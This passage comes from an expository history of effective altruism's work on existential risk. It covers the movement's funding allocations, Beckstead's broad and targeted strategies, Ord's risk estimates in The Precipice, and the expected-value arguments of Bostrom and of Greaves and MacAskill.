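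How neglected a problem is also depends on how broadly the researcher defines it. Governments and foundations spend billions of dollars to prevent pandemics, so pandemic prevention as a whole is not especially neglected. Engineered pandemics look neglected only if a hospital's preparations for influenza count as work on a separate problem, even though some of the same laboratories, vaccines and protective equipment would help with both.

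The method may also have confirmed what the founders already believed. Anyone who accepted the guesses from the 2008 Oxford conference would have ranked AI and engineered pandemics above nuclear war on importance alone. But effective altruists did not copy the whole list. Nanotechnology weapons had tied with AI for first place, yet nanotechnology has no category of its own in 80,000 Hours' later figures for the movement's spending.

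### Where the money and people went

*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) gives the most detailed estimate of spending before the pandemic. About $260 million of the $416 million total comes from Open Philanthropy's grants database, averaged over 2017–2019 because single large grants can distort one year's figures. The rest comes from GiveWell's reports and guesses about smaller donors. The table compares this spending with the causes the most engaged members worked on, and with the division of money and labour the movement's leaders thought ideal in 2020. It omits scientific research, US policy and some smaller causes.

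| Cause | Money in 2019 | Share of money | Share of members' work | Leaders' ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | $185 million | 44% | 6% | 9% |
| Animal welfare | $55 million | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| Biosecurity | $41 million | 10% | 4% | 9% |
| AI risk | $40 million | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| Building the movement, rationality and comparing causes | $26 million | 6% | 37% | 23% |
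| Other global catastrophic risks | $11 million | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Other work on the long-term future | $1.8 million | Under 1% | – | 9% |

In 2019, AI, biosecurity and the other long-term causes received about $94 million, or 23% of the movement's funding. Global health received almost twice as much, although only 6% of the most engaged members' work was on it. AI was far more prominent among the movement's staff than in its grants.

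The leaders wanted about half of all resources to go to AI and the other long-term causes, and only 9% to global poverty. The event where they were surveyed had a high concentration of staff from longtermist organisations, so they were not a neutral sample. The leaders also wanted 9% to go to broad strategies, such as improving how institutions make decisions. 80,000 Hours thought these strategies were getting 1% at most. Open Philanthropy did not fund such work, and 80,000 Hours knew of no other donor in the movement who gave it more than $1 million a year.

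Spending on the long-term future then rose sharply. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched a philanthropic fund for improving humanity's long-term prospects. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that it might spend as much as $1 billion that year. In its first public account of its grants, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed 262 grants and investments by June, worth about $132 million:

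| Area | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10 million |
| Institutions that improve knowledge and reasoning | 21 | $8 million |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7 million |
| Relations between great powers | 6 | $2 million |
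| All other areas | 41 | About $20 million |

Within about four months, the fund had committed half as much to AI as the whole movement had spent on it in 2019. One grant of $1.2 million went to SecureBio, which wanted companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody could buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. The fund also gave more than 100 "regrantors", including outside experts, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and its staff usually approved or rejected their proposed grants within 72 hours. It funded 69 of the more than 1,700 applications it received through an open call. The staff had hoped to attract technology entrepreneurs from outside the movement, but most of the promising proposals came from effective altruists or people already working in these areas.

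By September 2022, the FTX Future Fund had promised more than $210 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). It probably paid out much less before FTX collapsed that November, since the EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts its grants at around $100 million.

EA Forum's history of the movement reports that existential risk and other longtermist work received 34.3% of effective altruist funding in 2022. The share was 23% in 2019, but the two figures may not cover the same grants. *Historical EA funding data* counts $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. That total excludes roughly a fifth of Open Philanthropy's spending, which went to causes such as criminal justice reform, and its 2022 figures are projections.

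### New institutes and new researchers

Some of this money went to organisations that had studied existential risk before the movement existed, such as Bostrom's institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which works on AI safety. Beard and Torres also credit effective altruists with helping to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2012) at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute (2014) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016). Policy organisations also received support, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

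In 2018 Hilary Greaves, who had moved from the philosophy of physics to moral philosophy in order to do more good, established the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Philosophers and economists there studied how to compare causes and whether anyone could predictably improve the far future. Many of the arguments about longtermism in academic journals came from this institute, which the movement had helped to build.

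The movement's career advice also directed people into the field. From about 2015 its main organisations put less emphasis on earning to give, because billionaires had promised large sums while people able to do the research were scarce, especially in AI safety, which often required advanced technical training. Gleiberman found that from 2016 on, 80,000 Hours consistently put AI and existential risk at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems. A talented student who might have gone into banking to pay for malaria nets would now hear that she could do more good by studying machine learning.

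80,000 Hours estimated that about 430 of the most engaged effective altruists worked on AI in 2019, 239 on other global catastrophic risks and 96 on biosecurity. If each person's work was worth $100,000 a year, the labour on AI was worth $43 million, slightly more than donors spent on it. 80,000 Hours warns that the $100,000 figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, but it suggests that recruitment may have mattered about as much to AI safety as grants did.

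### What would have happened anyway?

The field would have existed without effective altruism. Bostrom had defined existential risk, founded an institute and organized a research conference before Ord launched Giving What We Can. The field had other wealthy supporters. The Thiel Foundation and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, also donated to it and co-founded the Cambridge centre.

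These people are difficult to separate from the movement. Tallinn and Peter Thiel gave keynote speeches at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, so the movement may have influenced some of their later gifts. But Tallinn might well have helped to found the Cambridge centre even if he had never heard of effective altruism, in which case Beard and Torres would be giving the movement some credit that belongs to him.

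In 2019 the movement spent about $120 million on long-term causes and on its own growth and research. 80,000 Hours guessed that about $30 million of this came from donors other than Open Philanthropy. By that estimate, Open Philanthropy provided about $90 million, or three-quarters. If Moskovitz and Tuna had given only to global health, and nobody had replaced them, this work would have had about a quarter of its budget. The estimate leaves out funding from governments, universities and donors who did not identify with effective altruism, so the loss to existential risk research as a whole would have been proportionally smaller.

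The movement probably influenced how Moskovitz and Tuna used their money. They began working with GiveWell in 2011, and Open Philanthropy developed from that partnership. By October 2022, Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to work on the risks of advanced AI, according to MIT Technology Review. Without effective altruism, Moskovitz and Tuna might still have become interested in AI as the technology improved, but there is little reason to think they would have given as much so early. Effective altruism most likely turned a small existing field into a much larger one and changed its priorities.

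Global health giving did not fall during this expansion. GiveWell raised $293 million in 2020 and $595 million in 2021, according to figures from its own report included in *Historical EA funding data*. Its 2021 accounts run to the end of January 2022. In 2021, GiveWell directed more than $187 million to malaria nets and medicine, over two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy had ever directed to AI risk.

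These totals do not show whether global health funding would have grown even faster if effective altruists had never taken up existential risk. That depends on whether the same donors would have paid for both. 80,000 Hours notes that many people who give through GiveWell will not fund other causes, so their donations were never available for AI research. But Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who supported both causes from the same fortune and could have spent the AI money on bed nets.

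## From single threats to broader strategies, 2013–2020

Most of the money effective altruists spent on the long-term future funded efforts to counter particular threats, especially AI and engineered pandemics. In the same years, a few philosophers in the movement asked whether people could also improve the future in more general ways, such as through better schools or wiser governments. Two of them, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, gave the field much of its vocabulary for this question.

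### Changing the course of the future

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argued that humanity's actions matter most for their effects over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He called the rough path that the world will follow its development trajectory, and suggested picturing it as a set of graphs, each showing something such as wealth, happiness or scientific knowledge over time.

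A doctor who cures a child's blindness may do good in three ways. The child has a better life, which Beckstead called a proximate benefit. Her parents have more time to work and she later earns more, so the world may develop slightly faster along the same path. The cure might also cause a trajectory change, which lastingly alters the path itself. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change. Beckstead gave the destruction of a dolphin species that people really loved as an example of a much smaller one.

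Suppose that civilisation has a million years ahead of it, nearly all of them at a mature level worth one unit a year. With these invented figures:

- Reaching the mature level a year sooner adds at most 1 unit.
- Making every year 0.1% better adds about 1,000 units.
- Reducing the chance of extinction in the near future by 0.1 percentage points also adds about 1,000 units.

Bostrom's maxipok rule favours reducing existential risk. Beckstead thought people who care about the far future should consider all kinds of trajectory changes, because teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might do as much good as a small cut in extinction risk.

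The second option depends on the improvement lasting. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he mostly sped up development. The US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have been different, and it is now hard to change. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes a related possibility, in which society could settle into any of several stable conditions and an early push decides which. But the Constitution is less than 250 years old, so it is weak evidence that anyone can improve the world for a million years.

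Later generations could also correct many of our mistakes. But Beckstead thought they might not see something as a mistake if their values had changed, and that replacing a bad standard might not be worth the effort once it had become entrenched.

### Broad and targeted strategies

A targeted strategy addresses one identified threat, for example by preparing to deflect an asteroid. A broad strategy improves civilisation's general ability to handle the future. Beckstead's examples were better education, moral upbringing, science and political systems, and the spread of humanitarian values. He saw a spectrum between the two, with teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in the middle. In a July talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) contrasted work on specific "pivotal challenges" with work on humanity's capacity to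 meet many possible challenges.

EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* points out that the distinction between broad and narrow interventions combines how many causal paths lead from the work to the benefit with how many steps each path has. Peace could reduce existential risk through many long paths. A bednet saves lives through one short path, by keeping mosquitoes away from people. A scholarship for a student who may develop a vaccine against an engineered virus has only one path but many steps, so it is indirect but not broad.

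Broad work is attractive mainly because people can do it without correctly predicting future threats. Beckstead imagined someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to have good long-distance communication. He knows far too little to design one, but he could become a teacher or defend science against its political and religious enemies. The essayist Brian Tomasik made a similar argument about an altruist in 1800, who would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific issue but might have guessed that peace and wisdom would matter. The writer Gwern Branwen described an Englishman in 1500 who tries to save humanity by researching the Devil, but would have done more good by contributing to economic growth.

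*Can we know what to do about AI?* considers the same worry about present-day research. A highly targeted project might have no lasting effect on a distant event, fail to achieve its aim or make matters worse.

These historical examples are persuasive about prediction, but they do not show that broad work in 1500 or 1800 made humanity safer. The science and growth that Branwen praised led to both vaccines and nuclear weapons. The telephone example also concerns a benefit that later generations could pursue themselves. If people in 1500 had faced a threat of extinction, they could not have left it to their descendants.

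According to the EA Forum, Ord replies that comparisons with earlier centuries are misleading because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. A targeted strategy can now work directly on nuclear treaties and laboratory safety, options the Englishman of 1500 did not have. Ord adds that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted work, so people who disagree about the merits of each should still favour targeted work.

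If a 1% increase in either budget did equal good, a donation to targeted work would do tens of thousands of times as much good as the same donation to broad work. A supporter of broad work could reply that much of the broad budget goes to schools and universities. A scheme to teach government ministers how to judge probabilities might be neglected even though education as a whole is not.

By 2017 Beckstead was helping to choose Open Philanthropy's grants and had moved towards favouring targeted work. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, that he had once expected better-informed people to have some unpublished argument against worrying about AI, but had mostly not heard one. He also thought that broad goals such as economic growth were more popular and therefore less neglected. He thought people should lean towards broad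 work if they believed nobody could plan for new technologies more than five or ten years ahead, but he had become more confident that some dangers could be anticipated and prepared for.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Beckstead for 80,000 Hours, also objected that broad work such as promoting growth and better tools helps everyone, including people who cause harm deliberately or by accident. Beckstead agreed that the effect on the far future was debatable, but he thought faster growth was probably good overall, partly because growing societies tend to be more peaceful and more open to social progress. He also distinguished dangers that come with reaching a certain level of technology from dangers that accumulate each year, such as the risk of nuclear war. Faster progress could shorten the time spent at risk of nuclear war, but it would leave less time to prepare for powerful AI.

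Judging ordinary good deeds by their distant effects can also change whom it seems most important to help. In his thesis, Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because workers in rich countries are more productive and innovate more. But saving a life costs far more in a rich country. If a bednet charity saves a life for $5,500 and a rich government spends $1 million to save one, the government's spending would have to do about 180 times as much good per life saved, including ripple effects, to be worth the extra cost. Beckstead acknowledged that nobody knew how much ordinary actions affect the distant future, or even how reliably they improve it.

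### Existential hope and futures worse than extinction

Broad strategies are easier to compare with targeted ones if both can improve the future by degrees. *Existential risk and existential hope*, a 2015 paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, proposed a definition of existential risk that allows this, because it depends on how much expected value is lost. The comparison is harder under Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent loss.

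Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of a totalitarian state that humanity has a 1% chance of escaping. If the future has an expected value of 100 units before the state seizes power, and life under the regime is worth nothing, the takeover reduces the expected value to 1. It falls to 0 if the rulers later destroy the last chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count both events as existential catastrophes, because each removes most of the remaining expected value.

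A successful revolution would instead raise the expected value from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called the chance of something extremely good happening "existential hope", and they proposed the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks how useful the concept of a eucatastrophe is likely to be in practice. That depends largely on how good the future already looks. If humanity has an 80% chance of the best possible future and will otherwise go extinct, even guaranteeing the best future raises the expected value by only a quarter. If humanity will probably survive but achieve only a small part of what it could, the expected value could rise much more. MacAskill later developed this second possibility in his work on better futures.

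Expected value can also fall below zero. Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) are risks of suffering on a scale far greater than any in history, for instance under a cruel regime that spread through space and never fell. Suppose a good future is worth 100 units, extinction 0 and such a regime −100. Compared with the good future, extinction loses 100 units and the regime loses 200, so preventing the regime would be worth twice as much as preventing an equally likely extinction. Under maxipok, the two count equally, because neither is an okay outcome.

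People had raised this concern before the 2015 definition gave it a place in the theory. In 2013, Beckstead asked whether the expected value of the future might be negative, and he cited Parfit and Schopenhauer among those who had wondered whether suffering outweighs the good in the world. He tended to think it does not, and that the future would probably be good. Under the 2015 definition, someone who thought the expected value was negative would have to conclude, strangely, that extinction was not a catastrophe, because it would raise that value to zero.

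Even some people who see no loss in a missing happy future may want to prevent s-risks. Beckstead described to Wiblin the thought that if a utopia never comes about, nobody exists to complain. But if humanity prevents a future full of terrible lives, nobody exists to give thanks either, and few people would conclude that preventing it was worthless. Many people see no need to create a happy person, yet think it is bad to create someone whose life will be horrible. A person-affecting view that includes this asymmetry gives little reason to ensure a large, happy population, but a strong reason to prevent a large, miserable one.

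### The Precipice

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord named the present era after a narrow path along a cliff. He dates it from the first atomic explosion, when the danger from human technology began to exceed the danger from nature. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* reproduces his rough estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
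|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
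| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve, accounts for more than half of Ord's total. He thought it 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Participants in the 2008 Oxford conference had estimated that it was only five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, though their total of 19% was close to his. Ord gave unforeseen risks the same probability as engineered pandemics. Nobody can design a targeted strategy against a danger nobody has thought of, so this estimate supports broader preparation.

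The evidence behind the figures varies. In a 2019 talk, Ord explained that the fossil record puts an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 a century on estimates of natural risk, because species like ours have survived natural dangers for so long. No such record exists for AI or engineered viruses. He said that the total depended largely on his beliefs about these two threats and unknown ones, and that he didn't expect every reader to reach the same numbers from the evidence in his book.

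MacAskill put the risk of extinction this century at around 1%. Ord's figure is higher partly because it also includes catastrophes that leave survivors. 80,000 Hours considers both views plausible but warns that people who study these risks probably chose the subject because they already thought it was important, so their estimates are likely to be high.

In *A critique of The Precipice*, Weiler and three co-authors (2022) doubted that anyone could make such estimates reliably. They wrote that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and that a forecaster who is wrong about human extinction cannot learn from the mistake. The four disagreed about whether rough numbers are better than none.

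Weiler and colleagues also questioned Ord's advice on dividing money between threats. Ord proposed that when nobody knows which threats are easier to reduce, the world should spend on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. On his figures, AI would get more than half of the money and nuclear war less than 1%. Weiler and colleagues replied that researchers do know something about which threats are easier to reduce. Scientists understand how pandemics spread, and many of the remaining problems are in engineering and regulation, whereas experts on AI disagree even about how a disaster would unfold. If work on AI is much harder, the proportional rule gives it too much money.

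### Risk factors and existential security

Ord's table lists each risk separately, which can hide how one danger increases another. He used the term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself, and "security factor" for something that makes one less likely. To take invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance of a war between great powers this century, and that such a war would raise the risk from all other threats from 15% to 20%. Even if the war itself could never end civilisation, it would add one percentage point to the total risk, ten times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. Diplomacy could therefore matter more than its absence from the table suggests.

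In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) looked for defences that work against many threats. They matched a type of defence to each of three stages of a disaster: prevention when it begins to cause damage, response when it spreads worldwide, and resilience when it reaches everyone. In a pandemic, safer laboratories could prevent the outbreak, quarantine could contain it, and isolated refuges could keep some people alive. If each defence fails one time in ten when people need it, all three fail one time in 1,000, and halving any one of these rates halves the risk of extinction.

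Resilience depends least on knowing the threat. Weiler and colleagues proposed first raising resilience to an acceptable level, by protecting supplies of food, water, medicine and knowledge, and only then concentrating on specific risks. They admitted that this can seem brutal, because it means planning for humanity's survival on the assumption that many people will die.

Ord's long-term plan for humanity has three phases. In the first, people reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. Surviving the present century is not enough, because with a risk of one in six every century, humanity would have only about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. The plan therefore assumes that the current danger is temporary, an idea called the time of perils. In the second phase, "the long reflection", people take as much time as they need to work out which future would be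 best, and in the third they bring that future about.

The long reflection partly answers the complaint that nobody can say what humanity's "potential" is. Ord asks people today only to leave the choice of the best future open for others, not to make it themselves. Existential security is more difficult because it requires institutions that keep risk low forever, and institutions strong enough to do this might also be strong enough to oppress people forever. Ord counts permanent oppression, which he calls "a world in chains", as an existential catastrophe.

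Ord also tried to widen the moral case beyond utilitarianism by giving five grounds for protecting humanity: the harm to people alive at the time, the loss of the future, duties to past generations, the virtues of patience and prudence, and the possibility that intelligent life exists nowhere else. A reader could accept any of these without believing that happiness should be summed across future people.

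### What donors paid for

The movement's ideas about the future became broader than its spending. In 2019, effective altruists spent only $1.8 million, about 2% of their spending on long-term causes, on work outside AI, biosecurity and other global catastrophic risks.

The share is much larger if building the effective altruism movement counts as a broad strategy. Beckstead told Wiblin that promoting effective altruism lay between broad and targeted work. In 2019 a budget of $26 million covered this promotion, work on rationality, and research into comparing causes, the subject of the Global Priorities Institute. Adding all of it to the $1.8 million brings broad work to about 23% of a combined $120 million. But a movement that recruits people mainly to work on AI safety is using a broad method for a targeted purpose, so the lower figure is probably closer to what Beckstead had in mind in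 2013.

In 2017, Beckstead's favourite example of a broad strategy was the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. He imagined governments and pundits making precise predictions and being held accountable for their accuracy, which could improve decisions about many problems at once. By June 2022, the FTX Future Fund had committed about $17 million to broad work, including work on economic growth, relations between great powers, and institutions that improve knowledge and reasoning. This was about 13% of its grants and investments, compared with 38% for AI, biological risk and recovery from catastrophe.

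Schools, parenting and political reform were prominent in Beckstead's thesis but hardly appear in these accounts. The donors may have had good reason to give them little attention, since governments and families already spend vast sums on them. Beckstead also told Wiblin that he was much less sure which broad projects to support than he was of the case for preventing a global catastrophe.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney ask whether good opportunities exist beyond a few such projects. The usual arguments establish at most minimal longtermism, the view that reducing a small set of risks is extremely valuable at present. Expansive longtermism holds that there are many ways to improve the far future, that they determine the value of people's options in nearly every choice, and that this will remain true for decades even if society invests heavily in them. Greaves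 and Tarsney do not firmly conclude which view is more plausible.

On both views, a donor should fund the best projects on AI and pandemics while they still lack money. Once others have funded those projects, a minimal longtermist may do more good by buying bednets, while on the expansive view the donor should look for the next way to improve the far future. A teacher planning next year's lessons need not think about the next million years on the minimal view, but on the expansive view her choice may matter most for its effects on people who will live long after her pupils have died.

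## The expected-value case for small reductions in risk, 2013–2025

A donor who prioritizes work on AI and pandemics over bednets has to believe that a slightly lower chance of extinction is worth more than the lives of the children her money could save this year. Bostrom's 2003 calculation doesn't show whether she is right, because it compared safety with faster technology. In the following decade, he and Beckstead compared safety with saving lives, and in 2021 Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated the cost of each.

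### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. People's well-being matters equally whenever they live.
2. The future may contain an enormous number of people.
3. Some actions open to people today would change the probability of that future.
4. The right way to compare uncertain prospects is by their expected value.

Someone who accepts all four must multiply a small probability by an enormous number, and the product can exceed the value of anything a donor could achieve for people alive now. For extinction risks, the argument also relies on something like the total view.

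In his thesis, Beckstead based his case for shaping the far future on the claims that its expected value is "astronomically great" and that humanity could act to shape it in "not-ridiculously-small" ways. Even making the future one millionth better in expectation would be enough for the second claim. If the future holds a quadrillion good lives, one millionth of its value is equivalent to a billion such lives.

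Beckstead divided the moral part of the argument into four assumptions: the value of history depends on how well each period goes (period independence), a period full of good lives is better than an empty one (additionality), it makes no difference when a period occurs (temporal impartiality), and a gamble is worth its expected value (risk neutrality). Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Parfit among the defenders of temporal impartiality. Period independence is easier to doubt, because someone might think that after a million flourishing centuries, another million would add little. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of the dissertation, Beckstead accepted that if people significantly relax such assumptions, the far future matters much less and health in poor countries becomes more pressing.

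Many people find the conclusion hard to believe. Beckstead replied that moral judgements have often been wrong, so we should trust our reactions to particular cases less and simple general principles more. He called his thesis unconventional and his support for it highly speculative, but he thought it could well be true and that most thoughtful people took it less seriously than they should.

Beckstead had directed research at Giving What We Can and worked as a summer analyst at GiveWell, according to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013). The argument led him to rate reducing suffering on factory farms much lower than before, relative to other causes, because he expected that work to do little to shape the far future.

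### Bostrom's hundred million lives

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013) begins with a future Bostrom considered conservative, in which nobody ever settles space, the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and a billion people live on it at any one time.

- 10⁹ people × 10⁹ years = 10¹⁸ years of life
- 10¹⁸ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives
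- One millionth of one percentage point = 0.000001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸
- 10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

A change in risk far too small for anyone to measure would therefore be worth as much as saving 100 million people.

Bostrom's result holds only if the reduction in risk is absolute, meaning that it is measured in percentage points. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that a "20% reduction" can mean a relative fall from 10% to 8% or an absolute fall from 30% to 10%. If a risk is only one in a million to begin with, reducing it by a millionth of one per cent of itself gives an expected gain of 100 lives, not 100 million. The calculation also assumes that avoiding the present danger secures every later century, which Thorstad and others have since disputed.

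Bostrom's larger estimate included minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe. On the figures from his 2003 paper, one star could power about 10²⁵ such minds, and if it shone for five billion years they would live for about 5 × 10³⁴ years between them. His total of 10⁵⁴ life-years corresponds to roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ stars. He then supposed that this total had only a 1% chance of being correct, and that somebody reduced existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. This, he wrote, would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give much more:

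- 10⁵⁴ life-years × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² life-years
- 10³² life-years ÷ 100 = 10³⁰ lives

The correct answer is ten billion times the one he stated, so the error doesn't weaken his argument. But if a figure can be wrong by a factor of ten billion and still look plausible, readers can't rely on common sense to catch an overestimate.

Bostrom suggested that "even the tiniest reduction" of existential risk has a higher expected value than an ordinary good such as saving a billion lives. That does not follow from his conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, under which saving a billion people for certain is better than any reduction in risk smaller than 1 in 10 million. His claim depends on his larger estimates, which assume that people settle other star systems and that minds can run on computers.

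### What Greaves and MacAskill claim

Bostrom calculated what a reduction in risk would be worth but not what it would cost. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) tried to estimate the cost in *The case for strong longtermism*, which also became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a 2025 collection that Greaves co-edited.

Greaves and MacAskill defend two claims about the most important decisions people face today. They have in mind how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. The axiological claim, about what is best, is that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The deontic claim, about what people should do, is that they ought to choose such an option.

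In "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use bednets as their benchmark for near-term benefits. They estimate that bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. This estimate excludes any effects on later generations. They acknowledge that a more speculative near-term project might do better, but their argument could still hold if the benchmark were considerably higher.

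Far-future benefits can be larger than near-term ones only if the effects of present actions last. Greaves and MacAskill look for conditions that would persist for a very long time once entered. Extinction is one, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Humanity's survival may be another. If people today can shift the odds between two such conditions, the effect lasts as long as the conditions do.

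### How many people might live

To estimate the number of future lives, Greaves and MacAskill took six scenarios from the researcher Newberry:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
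| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Scenarios with very large populations dominate the expected number of future lives, even for someone who thinks them very unlikely. If biological settlement of the Milky Way has a 1 in 10,000 chance, that possibility alone contributes at least 10³² expected lives. Pessimism has a much weaker effect, since a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number.

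Greaves and MacAskill consider 10²⁴ expected future lives a cautious main estimate, but they understand why someone would not want the argument to depend on settling the galaxy. They therefore add a low estimate of 10¹⁸, which a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System would justify. Their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ assumes ten billion lives a century for a million years, with no digital minds and nobody living beyond Earth.

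### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill's best-documented example is the search for asteroids. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. In more than 99% of the sky, it had also found every one at least ten kilometres wide. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by one of the larger asteroids would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce this chance by a twentieth. They conclude that each $100 lowered the risk of extinction by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Together, these figures imply that the chance of such an impact was roughly 1 in 1.4 million before the survey.

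Detecting asteroids is no longer such a good use of money, because the survey has already found most of the dangerous ones. Greaves and MacAskill put the remaining chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million, and the cost of finding any that remain undetected at up to $1.2 billion. On those figures, another $100 does less than a thousandth as much good as it did during the original survey.

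For pandemics they relied on a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems around the world. As Thorstad sets out their method, the cost of each year of life saved is

$250 billion ÷ (*N* × *L* × *R*)

where *N* is the number of existential biological catastrophes to expect in a century without the programme, *L* is the number of life-years that each would destroy, and *R* is the share of the risk that the programme removes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set *L* at 10¹⁶ (ten billion people for a million years) and *R* at 1%. They estimated *N* in three different ways:

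| Method | *N* | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 |
| Model 3 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 |

Thorstad lists $5.00 as the top of the range for Model 1, but the formula gives $0.50. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged the programme good value on every model. Bednets set a higher bar, since Thorstad estimates that the best work in global health costs about $100 per life-year, which falls inside the range for Model 2.

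Greaves and MacAskill set aside Model 1, which its creators considered flawed, and used a risk of about 1 in 22,000 over the century. They regard the estimate of the programme's benefits as very conservative, because the programme's cost is at the extreme upper end of what people expect and it would improve health care in general rather than focus on the outbreaks most likely to cause extinction.

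Greaves and MacAskill had no comparable data for AI. Survey estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI tended to fall between 1% and 10%. They assumed a chance of only 0.1% over the century, and estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would reduce this risk by at least 1%. This is an absolute reduction of at least 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.

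Together, the examples give these numbers of lives saved, or their equivalent, for each $100:

| Spending | If 10¹⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spaceguard, up to 2012 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
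| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If 10¹⁸ or more lives are at stake, every option in the table beats bednets by a factor of at least twelve. If 10¹⁴ are at stake, AI safety is the only option still open to donors that beats bednets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Readers who dismiss space settlement and digital minds must therefore rely on a guess about AI to justify choosing one of the remaining options over bednets.

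On the restricted estimate, the pandemic programme and bed nets are so close in cost-effectiveness that the choice of units can reverse their order. Before rounding, nets cost $4,000 per life saved, which is less than the programme's $5,500 per future life. But the model assumes that a future life lasts a century, so the programme costs $55 per year of life, below Thorstad's global health benchmark of $100.

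### Changing one input at a time

The AI calculation multiplies three uncertain numbers: the size of the future, the chance of a catastrophe, and the share of catastrophes that $1 billion would prevent. The next table starts from the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives and changes the assumptions.

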